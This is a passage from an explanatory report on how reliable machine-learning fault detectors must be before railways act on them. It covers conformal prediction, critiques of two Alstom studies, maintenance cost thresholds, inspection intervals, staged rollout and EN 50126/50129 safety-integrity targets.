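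Here that is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the true answer. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same rule to decide when to warn that an aircraft is approaching an unsafe state, so engineers can choose the rate of missed warnings in advance.

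The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its prediction sets are larger. A set that lists every possible fault always contains the right one but is useless to a mechanic, so coverage should be reported with the average set size.

For measurements, the method gives a range instead of a set. *Detecting Railway Track Irregularities Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) used sensor data from high-speed trains to estimate track irregularities, with an average error of 0.31 mm. The ranges contained 97.18% of the true values but were 2.33 mm wide on average, or nearly 1.2 mm either side of the estimate if they were symmetrical. With a range that wide, an estimate of 14 mm would not rule out that the track had passed a 15 mm limit, even though the 1 mm gap is about three times the average error.

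### Where the guarantee stops

The 99% is an average over all cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 switch movements are faulty. If the sets are right for all 980 normal movements but only ten of the faulty ones, coverage is 99%, yet the system has misjudged half the faults. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites proofs that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, the only general way to extend the guarantee to every individual case is to list every possible answer.

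Giving each fault class its own cut-off, calculated from examples of that class alone, can guarantee coverage for every class, but railways rarely have the data this requires. At 99% coverage, a class needs at least 99 calibration examples. With 98, the cut-off would be the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which doesn't exist. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) explains that the cut-off is then infinite, so the class appears in every set regardless of the reading.

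The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples that engineers might have drawn, but they have only one. Even with 99 examples, there is a 14% chance that the true coverage for that class is below 98%.

The calibration cases must also resemble the new ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. A hundred readings from one worn switch don't meet this condition if the next fault will be in another switch, nor do cases from a test bench if the model will be used on a metro.

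### Point machines on a test bench and in service

In 2025, engineers at Alstom, a French maker of trains and signalling equipment, published two studies that apply conformal prediction to railway faults. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) covers point machines, the motor units that move switch blades. A point machine draws a burst of power as the blade starts to move, a steady amount as it moves and another burst at the end. Friction, an obstacle, a power fault or misaligned parts change this pattern.

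| Machine type | Setting | Machines | Days | Movements | Movements with a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ | Test bench | 1 | 9 | 1,110 | 754 |
| P80 | Test bench | 1 | 8 | 1,133 | 870 |
| MJ | Metro | 28 | 121 | 58,407 | Not labelled |
| EbiSwitch | Rapid-rail line | 17 | 60 | 13,119 | Not labelled |

All the labelled faults were induced on the bench, using one machine of each type. The engineers trained a neural network on 80% of the bench movements and tested it on the rest, about 222 for the MJ and 227 for the P80. They then applied the MJ model to the two railways. It flagged 178 movements on the metro and 21 on the rapid-rail line, and experts confirmed that all of them were anomalies.

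The study claims over 99.99% precision, under 0.01% false positives and negligible missed faults. The false-positive figure has the most support because the model raised no known false alarm in more than 71,000 movements in service. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as low as claimed if the movements were independent and nearly all were sound. But the movements came from only 45 machines, and the study doesn't state whether the experts examined the switches or only the power curves.

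The claimed precision is much higher than the data support. The bench tests and the two railways together produced roughly 520 alerts without an error, which supports a precision of at least 99.4%. Showing 99.99% would take about 30,000 correct alerts in a row. One obstructed switch can also produce dozens of alerts as it moves back and forth, and the study doesn't report how many separate faults caused the 199 alerts in service.

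The evidence on missed faults is the weakest. On the railways, nobody checked a sample of the unflagged movements, and Ci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know what the system missed on the EbiSwitch machines. The reported miss rate of 0.12% comes from the MJ bench, where the test set contained only about 151 faulty movements. A single miss would give a rate of 0.7%, so the 0.12% must come from some other count or average, which the study doesn't explain. The random split also put movements of the same machine, under the same induced faults, into both training and test data.

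The conformal step used half of each test set for calibration, with a coverage target of 95%. That leaves about 12 power faults on the MJ for calibration, but a guarantee for that class would need at least 19. The study shows one example of the output and reports neither the coverage achieved nor the average size of the prediction sets. It correctly warns that the confidence level is not the probability that a single prediction is right, but its advice to maintainers treats "95% confidence" in an obstacle as that probability.

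The study doesn't report how long before a failure the model would raise an alert. The model classifies each movement as it happens, and nobody followed the flagged machines to see whether they would have failed. The results are good evidence that the model can recognise abnormal power curves on working railways, which is useful for directing maintenance staff. They don't show that staff can skip inspecting a switch because it has no alert.

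### Ten recordings of track-circuit faults

The second Alstom study is about track circuits, which show whether a section of track is occupied. In *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*, Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) studied a type that sends a signal from the middle of a section to a receiver in each direction. They wanted to identify a developing fault while the signal still looked normal to a specialist.

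The engineers recorded ten kinds of fault once each in a laboratory. Most were deteriorating contacts or connections. Two were broken rails, and one was poor contact between wheel and rail, which can hide a train from the circuit. Each recording starts with a healthy signal, follows the fault to the point of failure and returns to a healthy signal. The engineers cut the recordings into thousands of short, overlapping windows and trained a neural network to identify the fault from a single window.

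The network named the right fault in 99.31% of windows. In the one example the study describes in detail, it first named the right fault 0.83% of the way from the fault's start to the failure, compared with 58.95% for a conventional method. With conformal prediction set to 99% coverage, the sets of possible answers included the right one at least 99% of the time for each of the ten faults, and they contained 1.06 answers on average.

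These figures measure how well the network recognises ten recordings. Since there was only one recording of each fault, the training and test windows must have come from the same recording, and overlapping windows share part of their signal. Each fault has enough windows to meet the 99-example rule by count, with thousands available, but only one independent example. The test can't show whether the network would recognise a second broken rail on another line.

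The 99% confidence also adds little to the accuracy. The network's top answer was already right 99.31% of the time, so a set containing only that answer would reach 99% coverage on average. Two-answer sets mainly help with the few faults the network confuses.

The lead time is a percentage because the faults developed at laboratory speed. If a real fault took 100 days to develop in the same way, the network would identify it on the first day, and the conventional method would identify it with 41 days left. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a fault created in minutes in the laboratory could take months to develop on a railway, with some stages passing faster than others. They leave estimating the time to failure to future work and give no false-alarm rate for healthy circuits. Without that rate, it is hard to judge how useful the early detection is, because a system that constantly reported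 a fault would also report it early.

### When the railway changes

A well-calibrated model can later become unreliable without any change to its software, a problem engineers call drift. The readings may change, for example when a new sensor reads 5°F higher than the one it replaced. The same reading may also come to indicate a different level of risk, as when a workshop switches to a grease that makes healthy bearings run warmer.

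New fleets have different weights, suspensions and speeds. Repairs change what is normal for a piece of track, so a model may flag freshly tamped track as an anomaly. Conditions also change with the seasons each year. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025) ranks temperature among the most difficult and persistent causes of such shifts in vibration data. A model trained from April to September has no examples of frozen ballast in its data, and a conformal guarantee based on those months doesn't cover January.

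The most direct way to detect drift is to watch for rising errors. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that this method detects drift late, since errors may increase only after the data have changed. On a railway the delay is longer, because no one knows a prediction was wrong until someone examines the part.

Comparing new sensor readings with those from a reference period requires no inspections, and it easily reveals changes such as a jump in the average on the day a sensor was replaced. But many changes in the readings are harmless, and the comparison misses cases where the readings look the same but now correspond to a different condition of the track or train.

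Engineers can also track calibration over time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) introduces a chart that accumulates evidence of a mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual events, and signals when that evidence passes a limit. The chart requires only the predictions and outcomes, so a railway could use it on a supplier's model without access to its internal workings.

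Suppose a model gives each alert a 30% chance of being a real fault, but inspectors confirm only half as many faults as expected. After 20 alerts, they have found three faults instead of six. If the 30% figure were correct, a count that low would still occur by chance about one time in nine. After 100 alerts, they have found 15 instead of 30, and a count that low would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. At ten alerts a month, collecting 100 takes ten months. A railway that already knows about a change, such as a new fleet, therefore shouldn't wait for alerts to accumulate if it can check a batch of cases straight away.

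Some models keep learning as conditions change. Lourenço, Osório and colleagues designed one for trackside sensors that detect flat or uneven wheels (*Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection*, 2026). It mixes stored older examples into each round of training, because a network trained only on new data tends to lose what it learned before. The tests included periods of fast, heavily loaded trains and of slow, lightly loaded ones.

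All the data came from simulation, and the "summer" and "winter" periods differ in traffic rather than weather. The simulated healthy trains had six loading patterns, but every train with a faulty wheel was fully loaded, so some of the model's accuracy could have come from detecting the load rather than the fault. The study shows that such a method can work in principle, but a real winter or change of fleet would be a much harder test.

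### Letting the model answer "unknown"

An ordinary classifier can only assign labels from its training data. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* notes that such models give no warning when they fail on unfamiliar inputs. If a type of damage was not in the training data, the model will label it as the most similar known fault or, worse, classify the part as normal.

The alternative is open-set diagnosis, which *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines as classifying known conditions while rejecting unknown ones. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) gives a simple rule for bearings. The model places each reading on a kind of map where similar readings lie close together, and measures its distance to the nearest known class, *d*₁, and to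 the second nearest, *d*₂. It answers "unknown" if either

*d*₁/*d*₂ > 0.3 or *d*₁ > 3*σ*

where *σ* is the normal spread of the nearest class. The first condition catches readings that lie between two classes, and the second catches readings far from all of them. With *d*₁ = 2, *d*₂ = 10 and *σ* = 0.5, the reading is clearly closest to one class, but it is four standard deviations away, so the answer is "unknown".

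The researchers tested the rule partly on laboratory bearings that engineers had damaged by electrical discharge. The "unknown" faults combined damage to the inner and outer rings, which the model had already learned separately. A fault with an entirely new cause could be easier to reject or much harder.

Conformal prediction can also produce an empty set when no answer scores well enough. Mukherjee and colleagues propose treating an empty set as a sign of a new fault. This warning is useful but unreliable, because an unfamiliar reading can still score highly for a known fault. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to faults that were absent from the calibration cases.

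A model's results look better when the cases it declines to classify are left out, so an evaluation should count those cases too. Suppose 100 parts are faulty, and the model answers "unknown" for 20 of them and catches 78 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 97.5% on the cases it answered, but it caught only 78% of all the faults by itself. Whether the railway catches the faults in the 20 "unknown" parts depends on the people who receive those cases.

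The people who review cases the model rejects as unknown need time and the original readings. If a network has 10,000 switch movements a day and the model rejects 1% of them, there are 100 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of work a day. A railway that can't staff this may be tempted to record "unknown" as "no fault found", which would hide any unfamiliar faults among those cases.

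## Matching the maintenance decision to the model's confidence

A 1% chance that a wheel bearing is failing is too low to justify scrapping the bearing, but may be high enough to justify inspecting it. How reliable a model must be to guide repairs therefore depends on what the railway does with the prediction, what that action costs and how much harm it prevents.

### A threshold based on costs

Let *p* be the probability that a part is faulty, *C* the cost of acting, and *H* the harm that acting would avert if the part is faulty. Doing nothing costs *pH* on average, and acting costs *C*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* < *pH*, or

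*p* > *C*/*H*

In a hypothetical case, a fault will certainly cause a $5 million derailment unless someone deals with it. A $2,000 inspection is worth its cost if the probability of the fault is above 0.04% (2,000/5,000,000), and a $20,000 train stop is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.4%. At 0.4%, the railway would break even if 249 of every 250 stops were unnecessary.

*H* is the harm averted, which is usually less than the cost of the accident. If inspectors find the fault only 80% of the time, the inspection averts $4 million on average and its threshold rises to 0.05%. Most faults never derail a train. If one fault in 50 would cause a derailment before the next routine check, the average harm is $100,000 per fault, and the thresholds rise to 2% for the inspection and 20% for the stop. A railway therefore needs to know how often a fault leads to an accident as well as how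 often an alert is right.

The cost of acting is also easy to get wrong. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule from earlier research on replacing parts. Under this rule, a part is replaced when its chance of failing before the next decision exceeds the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a replacement after failure. If a planned replacement costs $5,000 and a replacement after failure costs $50,000, the threshold is 10%.

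Kamariotis and colleagues explain that this rule gives poor decisions because it compares costs only one step ahead. The railway will have to replace the part eventually, so replacing it now wastes only its remaining use. For a part that lasts ten years, one month of use is worth about $42, while waiting a month risks an extra $45,000. If the risk keeps rising, replacement pays once the chance of failure within the month passes about 0.1%, a hundredth of the simple rule's threshold. Kamariotis and colleagues instead tune the threshold to minimize long-run cost, using the full histories of parts that ran to failure. They used simulated jet engines, and few railways have enough such histories to do the same.

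### Deaths, doubtful probabilities and limited crews

The rule becomes hard to use when the harm includes deaths. If the railway values each death prevented at $10 million (another invented figure), a derailment that kills ten people costs $105 million, and an inspection is worth its cost at any probability above about 0.002%. By the rule of three, it would take more than 150,000 clean examinations to show that the probability for a group of parts is lower than that. In practice the railway would have to inspect everything, as it would under a fixed schedule.

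The rule also doesn't account for who bears the risk. The railway saves the $2,000, but passengers and people living beside the line may be harmed if a train derails. It is safer to use the rule to decide when to do more than the regulations require, but not when to do less.

Underestimating a risk does more damage than overestimating it. If a model puts the risk at 0.02% when it is really 0.1%, the railway skips a $2,000 inspection that would have averted $5,000 of harm on average. If the model makes the opposite mistake, the railway spends $2,000 to avert $1,000. An overestimate wastes at most the cost of the inspection, but an underestimate can lead to a derailment, so a cautious railway uses the high end of the plausible range. For example, if inspectors examine 500 low-scoring parts and find no faults, the fault rate could still be 0.6%, which is 15 times the inspection threshold of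 0.04%. They would need to examine about 7,500 parts without finding a fault to show that the rate was below the threshold.

In *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning*, Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2022) tested how much such uncertainty matters. They used ten years of track measurements from Swiss Federal Railways to choose between doing nothing, tamping the track and renewing the ground beneath it. They agreed the costs with the railway in relative units: 50 for tamping, between 2,050 and 4,050 for renewal, and 8,000 for six months of running trains on track in the worst of four conditions. The last figure is meant to cover everything from delays to the risk of derailment, and they admit it is hard to estimate.

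Arcieri and colleagues found that the best action for track in the second-worst condition was renewal when they used only average estimates of how track deteriorates, but tamping when they allowed for the full range of plausible estimates. The average cost of the two approaches differed by less than 1% in simulations where the planner knew the track's true condition, and the advantage of using the full range disappeared when the planner had to infer the condition from measurements.

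Relying on one plausible version of the model was riskier. The worst such plan cost 16,497 over 25 years, compared with about 14,500 for the plan that allowed for uncertainty and 16,072 for tamping every six months. Relying on the wrong model can therefore cost more than following a fixed schedule. When the track's condition was unclear, the planning software mostly chose tamping, which is cheap and helps in most conditions.

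The decision also depends on how much work crews can do. Phusakulkajorn and colleagues, who include engineers from the Dutch and German railways, note that railways struggle to respond to daily fault detections because staff are few, track closures are short and standards still assume inspection at fixed times. If 40 alerts exceed the threshold and a crew can visit 10 places a night, the crew should go where it can avert the most harm per hour of work, which is not always where a fault is most likely. A 30% chance of a fault that would cause $20,000 of delays has an expected cost of $6,000, while a 1% chance of a $5 million derailment has an expected cost of $50,000. If the crew can't reach a dangerous place in time, the railway needs to protect trains in some other way, usually by slowing them.

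Consilvio, Solís-Hernández and colleagues ranked work in this way for 300 track circuits on a 20 km Italian line (*On Applying Machine Learning and Simulative Approaches to Railway Asset Management*, 2020). One model flagged circuits with abnormal readings, and another estimated how badly each failure would disrupt the line. Of the flagged anomalies, 67% led to a failure, and the system predicted 80% of all failures, with 3.5 days' warning. In a laboratory comparison with the line's existing maintenance plan, the new plan cut the risk of disruption by 15% and working hours by 17%.

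These failures delay trains but don't endanger them, so missing one in five is tolerable. It would be alarming for broken switch blades.

### From watching to stopping the train

The table lists six possible responses from least to most disruptive. The costs are invented, and the probabilities again assume that the fault would certainly cause a $5 million derailment and that the action would certainly prevent it.

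| Action | Cost | Worth it above | Lead time needed | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | $50 | 0.001% | Until the next reading, plus time to respond to it | An analyst reviews the trend |
| Inspect at the next chance | $500 | 0.01% | Until the next planned closure or depot visit, plus repair time | A qualified person measures the part before closing the alert |
| Inspect now | $2,000 | 0.04% | Hours, including travel | The same, with protection from trains |
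| Restrict speed | $10,000 | 0.2% | Long enough to warn drivers | A qualified person examines the track before lifting the restriction |
| Remove from service | $15,000 | 0.3% | Long enough to reach a yard safely | A mechanic examines the part and records its condition |
| Stop the train | $20,000 | 0.4% | Longer than the train takes to stop | The crew stops first, then examines the train before moving it |

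Each percentage comes from comparing the action with doing nothing. To choose between two actions, the railway must compare the extra cost with the extra harm averted. A bearing with a 5% chance of failing next month easily passes the threshold for stopping the train, but an inspection at the next yard would prevent the same accident for at most a tenth of the cost. If the bearing may fail within the hour, the inspection would come too late, and stopping the train is the only useful action on the list.

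If there is enough time, a person can check the alert before the railway disrupts any traffic; otherwise, the railway has to act first and check afterwards. Automatic stopping therefore needs a more reliable alert than the cost rule alone suggests. Crews that find nothing in 249 stops out of 250 may respond more slowly to the next alarm, and the $20,000 does not include that loss of trust.

US rules on internal rail defects already vary how quickly railroads must check a suspected defect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires them to check the most severe ultrasonic indications immediately. A rule in the Federal Register (2014) gave them four hours to check certain others, so that the test car could improve safety elsewhere by covering more track and finding more of the serious defects.

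Once someone confirms a defect, the Code of Federal Regulations requires further steps. In the 2002 edition, one step was for the railroad to bolt joint bars, steel plates that hold the rail together, across the defect within 20 days. On the main classes of freight track, trains could run over the defect at no more than 30 mph until the bars were bolted on and 50 mph afterwards.

### The time between detection and failure

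Maintenance engineers call the time from when a fault first becomes detectable until the part fails the P-F interval, for "potential failure" and "functional failure". It limits how far apart measurements can be. Let *I* be this interval, *m* the time between measurements, and *r* the time the railway needs to review an alert, reach the part and repair it. In the worst case, the fault becomes detectable just after a measurement. To be sure of *k* chances to find it in time, the railway needs

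*km* + *r* ≤ *I*

If a rail crack is detectable for 120 days before the rail breaks, and the railway needs 20 days to respond, it must find the crack by day 100. Testing every 100 days guarantees one chance to find the crack in time, testing every 50 days guarantees two, and testing every 33 days guarantees three. Extra chances help because any test can miss a crack, although a later test may miss it for the same reason.

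The interval should be the shortest plausible one, because an average hides the fast-growing faults. If some cracks break the rail within 40 days, a test every 50 days catches only 40% of them in time, even if the test never misses a detectable crack. The problem is hardest on busy lines. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Rail Integrity and Track Safety Standards* (2020) points out that heavy traffic makes defects grow faster and leaves less time for inspecting the rail.

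The same formula shows when continued monitoring is unsafe. After the overheated bearing passed Salem, the next reading came too late to prevent the derailment, so the railroad would have had to act on the first warning.

A cancelled test also uses up part of the interval. In *Value of rail inspection reschedules*, Bin Osman and Kaewunruen (2018) propose comparing the cost of rescheduling disrupted inspections with the resulting change in risk from finding a defect late. They estimate that repair and maintenance cost about 30–35% more per rail-mile when a missed defect leads to a broken rail. That figure is useful for budgeting, but a railway that left derailment costs out of the comparison would postpone too many tests.

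A railway can also use a model to decide when to measure the track next. On the Queensland commuter line, a recording car runs every three months. Truong-Ba and colleagues calculated how long the railway could wait after each run without raising the chance that track would reach the immediate-repair threshold before the next one. If the largest vertical deviation was 8 mm and the largest sideways deviation was 15 mm, the railway could wait five months.

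In 2,000 simulations of ten years each, the flexible schedule avoided only two or three of about 40 runs, while the number of failures stayed similar. The car covers the whole line, so the worst of 182 stretches determines the date for all of them, and tamping on this line often leaves the track fairly uneven. The simulations used the same deterioration model that set the dates, so they could not reveal that model's errors, such as ranges that proved too narrow on real measurements. Truong-Ba and colleagues mention that the same method could be used more safely by keeping the number of runs the same and timing them to reduce failures.

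### Adding an inspection or dropping one

An alert that leads to an extra inspection can be useful even if it is usually wrong. The best railway evidence comes from continuous ultrasonic testing in the United States, where the test car runs without stopping and remote analysts sort its suspect readings into three priorities. People then check every suspect location on site.

| Priority | Typical reading | Share that are real defects |
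|---|---|---|
| One | Likely defect of a severe type or size | 95–99% |
| Two | Clear sign of a less severe defect | 65–70% |
| Three | Unfamiliar or unclear | Under 2% |

Low-confidence, priority-three readings account for about 85% of all confirmed defects, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. For every 100 confirmed defects, crews must visit more than 4,250 priority-three places to find 85, and only about 20 other places to find the remaining 15. A railroad that ignored these low-confidence readings would avoid more than 99% of the visits but miss most of the defects. The agency decided that railroads must keep checking all of the priority-three readings.

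A clean result that cancels an inspection needs different evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 bearings, those without alerts still have a 0.42% chance of being faulty, about ten times the 0.04% threshold for a $2,000 inspection. The system would need a sensitivity of about 98% to bring that chance below the threshold. To demonstrate this, it would have to detect about 150 separate faults in a row without a miss.

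The result depends on assuming that every faulty bearing would derail a train. If only one in 50 would, the threshold is 2%, and leaving the unflagged bearings alone costs less than inspecting them. The alerts, at 32% precision, are worth following up under either assumption. A large error in the estimated harm can therefore reverse a decision to drop an inspection without changing a decision to add one.

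Whether a model can safely replace inspectors also depends on which faults each finds and how early, as well as how many. If inspectors find 60 of 100 faults and a model finds 70, with 45 found by both, the two together find 85. Replacing the inspectors with the model raises the total from 60 to 70, but the railway then misses the 15 faults that only the inspectors found. The railway becomes less safe if those 15 are mostly cracked switch blades and the model's extra finds are mostly slight dips in the track. If 15 of the model's 70 alerts also come too late for a repair, it catches only 55 faults in time, fewer than the inspectors did.

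A system that replaces an existing check should catch at least as many faults of each dangerous kind as that check did, early enough for the railway to act. If the system can't detect a kind of fault, such as a washed-out drain, the railway needs to keep another check for it.

### The case for fewer scheduled inspections

Scheduled inspections can miss many faults. In the Federal Railroad Administration's 2017 comparison, inspectors riding in a truck missed 57% of the known track problems. A railway that keeps such inspections but demands near-perfect sensitivity from a model may delay an improvement.

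Inspection also endangers workers. If each visit to the track has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a worker, valuing a death at $10 million adds only $100 to the cost of a visit and hardly changes the threshold. But one worker would die on average in every 100,000 visits, and a programme of that size should prevent more deaths than it causes. Dismantling a sound part can also damage it.

Some evidence suggests that fixed schedules also waste money. In the Swiss simulations, the plan that allowed for uncertainty cost about 10% less than tamping every six months. *Towards Smart Maintenance* (Foeken, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, estimates that predictive maintenance would cut the cost of maintaining freight wheels by 31–48% over 20 years. These savings are modelled and do not show that fewer inspections would be safe.

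A model that replaces an inspection should have to outperform that inspection as people actually carry it out, given how often they inspect and how many defects they miss. This standard can be much lower than perfection, but a railway has to test its inspectors to know how good the model must be.

### Introducing a system in stages

A railway can gather most of this evidence before it relies on the system. Foeken recommends introducing predictive maintenance in phases, because small steps limit the risk and build confidence among the organisations involved. The table gives one possible sequence of phases with illustrative criteria. A railway would have to set its own criteria for each kind of fault.

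| Stage | Use of the alerts | Pass criterion | Reversal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Engineers record alerts but don't show them to inspectors | Over a full year, the system catches at least 30 separate faults in time and produces no more alerts than staff could check | A new sensor or software version restarts the test |
| Advice | Inspectors follow up alerts and keep all existing inspections | Staff check every alert on time, and inspectors find as many faults as before at unflagged places | Checks fall behind, or inspectors start to miss more at unflagged places |
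| Setting priorities | Alerts decide the order of inspections, within the old deadlines | Staff find dangerous faults earlier on average, and none later than the old deadline | A dangerous fault at a low-priority place goes past its deadline |
| Partial replacement | The railway drops some inspections, for proven fault types only, on randomly chosen lines | The system's plausible minimum sensitivity is at least that of the old check | Random checks find more missed faults than the plan allows, or conditions change |

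Silent running is the only stage in which the alerts can't influence the inspectors, so it gives the fairest comparison. A separate engineer should still act on any alert that suggests immediate danger, and those cases should be recorded apart from the rest.

A new system can partly replace an existing check only if the lowest plausible value of its sensitivity, the share of faults it catches, is higher than the check's. If the old check catches 60% of faults and the new system catches 75 out of 100, the system passes because its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 65%, which is above the old check's 60%. A system that catches 15 out of 20 also catches 75%, but it fails because its true sensitivity could be close to 50%.

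The trigger for returning to the old inspection schedule has to be based on missed faults, unlike the limits in the US track waiver, which are based on reported defects. A railway that dismisses its inspectors or lets their qualifications lapse can't return to that schedule quickly. Until the new schedule has worked through several winters and at least one change of equipment, the railway should keep enough trained staff to resume the old one.

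Continuous rail testing was introduced cautiously in the US, and the process took eleven years. Railroads began using it under individual waivers in 2009, and the regulator made it a general option only in 2020. The change gave railroads more time to check most suspect locations, with proposed limits of 36 or 84 hours depending on severity, but no extra time for suspected broken rails. People still had to check the suspect locations, and railroads still had to carry out all the required rail tests. This experience therefore supports giving people more time to check, but it provides little evidence for reducing the amount of checking they do.

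### Who may overrule an alert

It should be easier to tighten the response to a prediction than to relax it. An inspector who sees something wrong should be able to slow or stop trains whatever the model's score. A qualified person should relax the response only with new evidence, normally from examining the part. A traffic controller under pressure to keep trains moving should not be able to relax it alone.

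US track rules have long given such decisions to named people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), a designated person had to decide whether track with a defective rail could stay in use. For certain defects, only someone with at least a year's experience supervising track maintenance could authorise a speed. Newer rules apply the same principle to automated measurement. According to a February 2026 copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, when a machine reports wear where the rail sits on its sleepers, a fully qualified person must be able to check each place, and the railroad must complete that check within 48 hours.

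For the most urgent alerts, the train should stop without anyone having to confirm the fault first. The driver may still need authority to move slowly out of a tunnel or off a bridge before the crew examines the train. Less urgent alerts need a named owner and a deadline, after which they pass automatically to someone else. Norfolk Southern's monitoring desk had no such automatic handover when its only analyst overlooked the warning from Salem.

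The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) required inspectors to write and sign a basic record on the day of the inspection, stating which track they had inspected, what was wrong and where, and what they had done about it. The railroad had to keep the record for at least a year.

An overruled alert needs a more detailed record, which should include the original readings, the score and threshold, the software version, the name of the person who overruled it and their reason. The record should also show what anyone later found at that location, which may take more than a year to emerge.

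With these records, the railway can check its staff's decisions as well as the model's predictions. If staff overrule 200 alerts and a second inspector, who doesn't know about their decisions, finds ten real faults among them, the fault rate is 5%. This is far above the 0.04% threshold for a $2,000 inspection in the earlier example, and above the 2% threshold that applies if only one fault in 50 would cause a derailment. The railway would have good reason to require an examination before anyone closes such an alert.

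## What railway safety standards ask of a system that people rely on

A railway that checks overruled alerts learns only afterwards whether its staff decided well. European standards for signalling and other safety equipment require engineers to state, before the equipment is used, how often it may fail dangerously, and to show that it will not fail more often than that. Machine-learning models fit this process badly. How much that matters depends on whether people still inspect the track or train independently of the model.

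### From a hazard to a safety case

EN 50126 describes the overall process, EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment, and EN 50716 covers software. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023, though *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* still cites the older standard.

The process starts with a hazard, such as a signal that clears while a switch blade is not fully closed. Engineers estimate how bad the resulting accident would be and set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures per hour for that function. This rate determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, which determines how strictly they must specify, review and test the design. The supplier then writes a safety case, an argument that the equipment meets its target under stated conditions, and an independent assessor examines it.

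| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | One dangerous failure every | Failure-free hours needed to support the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 300 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 30 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 3 million |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 300,000 |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway uses of AI, equates SIL 4 with one failure every 100,000 years. That is true only at the strict end of the SIL 4 range, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The rate also applies to each function separately, so a network with 10,000 switches, each failing dangerously at 10⁻⁹ per hour, would have a dangerous failure about every 11 years on average.

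EU law also requires railways to follow a common safety method when they make a significant change. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out this method, which offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. A railway can follow a recognised code of practice, match a similar system that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk explicitly.

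A 2015 amendment added two numerical design targets for explicit estimates. If the failure of an electronic function could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷. A country can set stricter targets only through a formally notified national rule. The targets don't apply to purely mechanical parts, such as rails and axles.

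### Three billion hours without a failure

The rule of three also works for hours. If a function fails dangerously at a constant rate, *T* hours without a dangerous failure support a rate of at most about 3/*T* per hour, with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore require about three billion hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 600 years to accumulate them. The same fleet could support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour in six years. As with clean cases, a failure along the way would lengthen the test, and a new software version would normally restart it.

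Maintenance models are far from meeting these figures. The point-machine study by Ci and colleagues covered 45 machines over at most 106,000 machine-hours of service. Nobody checked whether the model missed any faults in that time. Even if it missed none, the data would only support a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ missed faults per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

Signalling engineers get round the problem by calculating the rate from the design. Suppose two independent channels each fail dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the equipment stops trains within an hour if they disagree. An accident then requires both channels to fail within the same hour, and the rate of that is about

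2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 1 hour = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is five times better than the strictest target, and each channel needs only about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but two copies of one neural network would miss the same crack. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one "that occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs", and a network's blind spots fit this definition well. The regulation requires developers to control such failures through safety and quality processes that come from recognised standards and are strict enough for the target.

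For ordinary software, those processes include writing down what the program must do and reviewing the code against it. A trained network has no line of code for "cracked blade" that a reviewer could check. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* reports that such models have no standard certification route because their behaviour is non-deterministic and hard to interpret. The difficulty of interpretation is the stronger reason. Developers can freeze a trained network so that it gives the same answer to the same input, but they can't work out from its weights how it will respond to an untested input.

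### Rates per hour and faults missed

An hourly rate suits equipment that protects trains continuously. The longer a track circuit runs, the more chances it has to fail, and it is dangerous from the moment it wrongly shows a section as empty. An inspection can do harm only when it misses a fault.

Suppose a line develops ten dangerous rail cracks a year and a detection system misses 10% of them. It then misses one a year, or about 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly 100,000 times the strictest target. To meet that target, it could miss no more than about one crack in a million. On a line twice as long with twice as many cracks, the same system would miss twice as many per hour, though it finds cracks equally well. No human inspector could meet such a target either, so a railway that applied it to every inspection method would have to reject them all.

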